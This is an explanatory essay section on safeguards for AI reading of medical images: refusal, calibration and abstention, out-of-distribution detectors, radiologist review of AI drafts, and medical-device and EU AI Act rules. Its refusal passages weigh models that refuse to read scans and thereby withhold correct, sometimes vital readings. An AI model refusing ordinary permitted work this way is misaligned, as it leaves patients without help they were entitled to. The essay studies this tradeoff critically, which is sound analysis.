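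The evidence discussed so far for luggage and vehicles comes from tests. STING-BEE measured errors on collected baggage scans, DriveBench on recorded street scenes and InCarEmo on acted scenes in parked cars. None of them studied whether such errors lead to accidents or missed weapons in practice.

Between November 2023 and April 2024, a generative model drafted reports for all plain X-rays at Northwestern in Chicago as part of normal clinical work. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes an evaluation that compared radiologists' speed with and without the drafts across 23,960 radiographs, half of them read with the model. Other radiologists reviewed the assisted readings. This evaluation is much closer to practice than a benchmark, but radiologists signed every report, so it doesn't show how a model would perform alone.

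### Refusal and its cost

The simplest safeguard is for the model to decline to read medical images, as GPT-4V and Claude 3 sometimes did in early tests. Declining has no downside when there is no image to read. Siddharth Vohra and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked GPT-5, Gemini and Claude about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images that the researchers had deliberately withheld. According to The National's *Patients warned off using AI chatbots for self-diagnosis as flaws revealed* (2026), the models declined in about 82% of 11,700 responses and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

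The invented diagnoses depended on the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of the young Black patients in the chest X-ray questions. The experiment measured what models do without an image, so it can't show how often they misread one or support The National's inference that almost one in five AI diagnoses could be false or misleading. Asadi and colleagues found a much higher rate of answers about missing images, over 60%, so the result also depends heavily on the models and the prompts.

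Refusing to read real images also withholds correct readings. In the example with 10,000 radiographs, a model that refused them all would prevent 1,020 errors but withhold 8,980 correct readings. Most of those would only have confirmed that a patient was healthy, but 160 would have identified a patient who needed treatment.

How much a refusal harms a patient depends on what they can do instead. Someone with an appointment next week loses little. The physician Robert Wachter argues, in comments reported by KIOS, that consulting AI is often still better than the alternatives for people who can't easily afford or reach a doctor. He was speaking of advice in general, and the argument is weaker for scans because models read them less reliably than they answer written questions.

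Two cases illustrate what a model could withhold by refusing to read a medical image. A mother posted that Grok had spotted a fracture in her daughter's wrist that doctors had missed, and that an orthopaedic specialist later confirmed it. LatestLY's *Grok AI Chatbot Diagnoses Wrist Fracture, Earns Praise From User* repeats her account without independent confirmation. The second case is better documented. *Missed Diagnosis of Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma on Noncontrast Computed Tomography* describes a kidney tumour that radiologists had not recognised as suspicious. When the doctors later ran the scan through an AI service, it flagged the tumour but put it in the wrong place and described how the tumour took up contrast dye, although the patient had received none. A rule that allowed only fully reliable answers would have suppressed the useful warning along with the errors.

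A model can avoid some of this harm by answering cautiously instead of refusing. It can give a warning that a scan may show something serious and that a doctor should look at it soon, without naming a disease. The warning helps only if the model doesn't give it for every scan.

### Stated confidence and abstention

A model that knows when it is likely to be wrong could answer the easy cases and abstain from the rest. Its stated confidence then has to match how often it is right, a property called calibration:

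P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. A user can then decide when to rely on it. Let L be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and r the cost of asking a specialist instead. Relying on an answer that is correct with probability p makes sense only if

(1 − p) · L < r, or p > 1 − r/L

If a wrong reading is 20 times as bad as a referral, the user should accept only answers that are more than 95% likely to be right. This rule fails if the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence.

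RadLE 2.0 deducts points for confident mistakes, and its results suggest that current models are not calibrated well enough. Radiologists scored clearly higher than every model, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had almost matched them on accuracy alone.

Calibration can also fail when a model is used at another hospital. Where half of the patients have the condition, the model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is correct in about 89% of its positive reports, so its confidence in them should be 89%. If its confidence stayed at 89% where only 2% of patients have the condition, only 14% of its positive reports would be correct. A hospital therefore has to check a model's calibration on its own patients.

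Models often fail to abstain even when the evidence is gone. MedGemma, for example, usually still gave a diagnosis after Wang and colleagues hid the main lesion in a skin image. They propose asking the model to describe the visible features before it decides. This may help, but the model can also invent the features it describes. Given an unaltered image of sarcoidosis, MedGemma diagnosed a common skin cancer, citing a "pearly or waxy" lesion that wasn't there.

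A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared eight systems on questions about chest radiographs. A version of MedGemma that received only the text scored higher than two systems that also received the image. Asking each question with and without the image would show which answers stay the same. A person could then review those answers, but an unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong, because the image and the patient's history often support the same diagnosis.

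Abstention, like refusal, withholds correct readings along with wrong ones, but on a smaller scale. Suppose the model in the example abstains on 1,500 of the 10,000 radiographs and these contain half of its 1,020 errors. The error rate on the rest falls from 10.2% to 6.0%, but the model also withholds 990 correct readings, almost two for each of the 510 errors it avoids. With better calibration, a larger share of the withheld readings would be wrong, so fewer correct ones would be lost for each error avoided.

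### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector can also check each image before the model answers and send any that are unlike the training data to a person. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so a detector built by anyone else has to rely on indirect signs.

OODBench gives an idea of how well such signs work, although Lin and colleagues built it as a test, not a detector. When both scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had flagged an object, GPT-4o's error rate was over four times as high as on ordinary objects. But it still answered about 65% of the questions about flagged objects correctly, so a system that withheld all those answers would again lose almost two correct answers for each wrong one it blocked. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the real loss is somewhat smaller.

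The method would be hard to use on scans because it needs the object's name in advance, which in practice is what the user wants to know. A detector could test the model's own answer instead, but CLIP matches scans with diagnoses so poorly that the detector would probably flag nearly every answer.

Recognising an unusual type of image is much easier than predicting an error. InternVL3-8B identified thermal images almost perfectly in ThermEval but made large mistakes about temperature. A detector that only recognises thermal images or radiographs would either block all of them or let the misreadings through. Lin and colleagues note that weaker models in particular often benefit from rejecting uncertain inputs. A useful detector for sensor images would have to be tested on how well it predicts errors, using answers known to be right or wrong for each type of image.

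### Human review

Most hospital systems rely on a person to catch the model's errors, and there are many to catch. In a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, reviewers found reports drafted by the medically trained model Harrison.Rad 1 clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings, compared with 79.6% for reports written by radiologists. The company that makes the model published these figures in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, but the evaluation was independent and covered 117 cases and 2,840 ratings. Radiologists often disagree with each other's reports, as the 79.6% figure suggests, so review can't remove every error.

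The most direct test of whether radiologists catch errors in drafts is small. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) gave three readers 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original reports, and the team had it insert one to three errors in half of them. When readers started from a draft instead of a standard template, the median time per report was 435 seconds rather than 573, and the final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors rather than 0.38.

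Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts may save time without compromising accuracy. With only 59 reports, however, the data are consistent with anything from about 0.45 fewer errors per report to 0.23 more, even assuming the reports are independent. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which helps a reader notice an invented nodule but not a real one that the draft omits. Four of the researchers work part-time for a company that sells radiology AI.

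Reviewers may also check less carefully over time. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists reviewed AI-generated drafts for 756 chest X-rays. The share they approved without changes rose considerably during the study, which the researchers interpreted as growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned which wording was acceptable, or they may have become less careful. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting a few known errors late in such a study.

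Software can help the reviewer. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 came close to radiologists at finding 150 errors that researchers had inserted into 100 of 200 reports. GPT-4 was given only the text, so it could catch a report that says "left" in one place and "right" in another, but not a well-written report that misses a tumour. The 2026 paper therefore also gives the language model scores derived from the image. It cautions that a model given both inputs may not use both, which is the problem the check was meant to catch.

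Human review probably works best when the reviewer reads the image first, has enough time, and knows which errors the model tends to make. It offers the least protection where the model's main benefit is speed, because careful checking reduces that benefit.

### What the rules require

Developers' terms put much of the responsibility on the user. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that under OpenAI's terms, ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and users rely on its output at their own risk. But Engadget notes that OpenAI encourages people to upload health records to ChatGPT Health. A disclaimer does little to prevent errors from causing harm if the product encourages the use it warns against.

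Whether medical-device law applies to a product depends largely on its intended purpose. In the United States, software intended to analyse medical images is a medical device, and its maker generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The EU's rules also start from the purpose the maker declares. A model sold to draft radiology reports must therefore meet requirements that may not apply to a general chatbot, even if patients give both the same scan.

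The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. It also asks that the people who oversee these systems stay aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. For cars, the Act leaves most of the detail to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

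Two international standards cover different risks from vehicle software. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed processor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a model misreading a clear picture of a junction. Manufacturers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard sets a minimum score for reading an image, so manufacturers have to justify the level of accuracy they accept.
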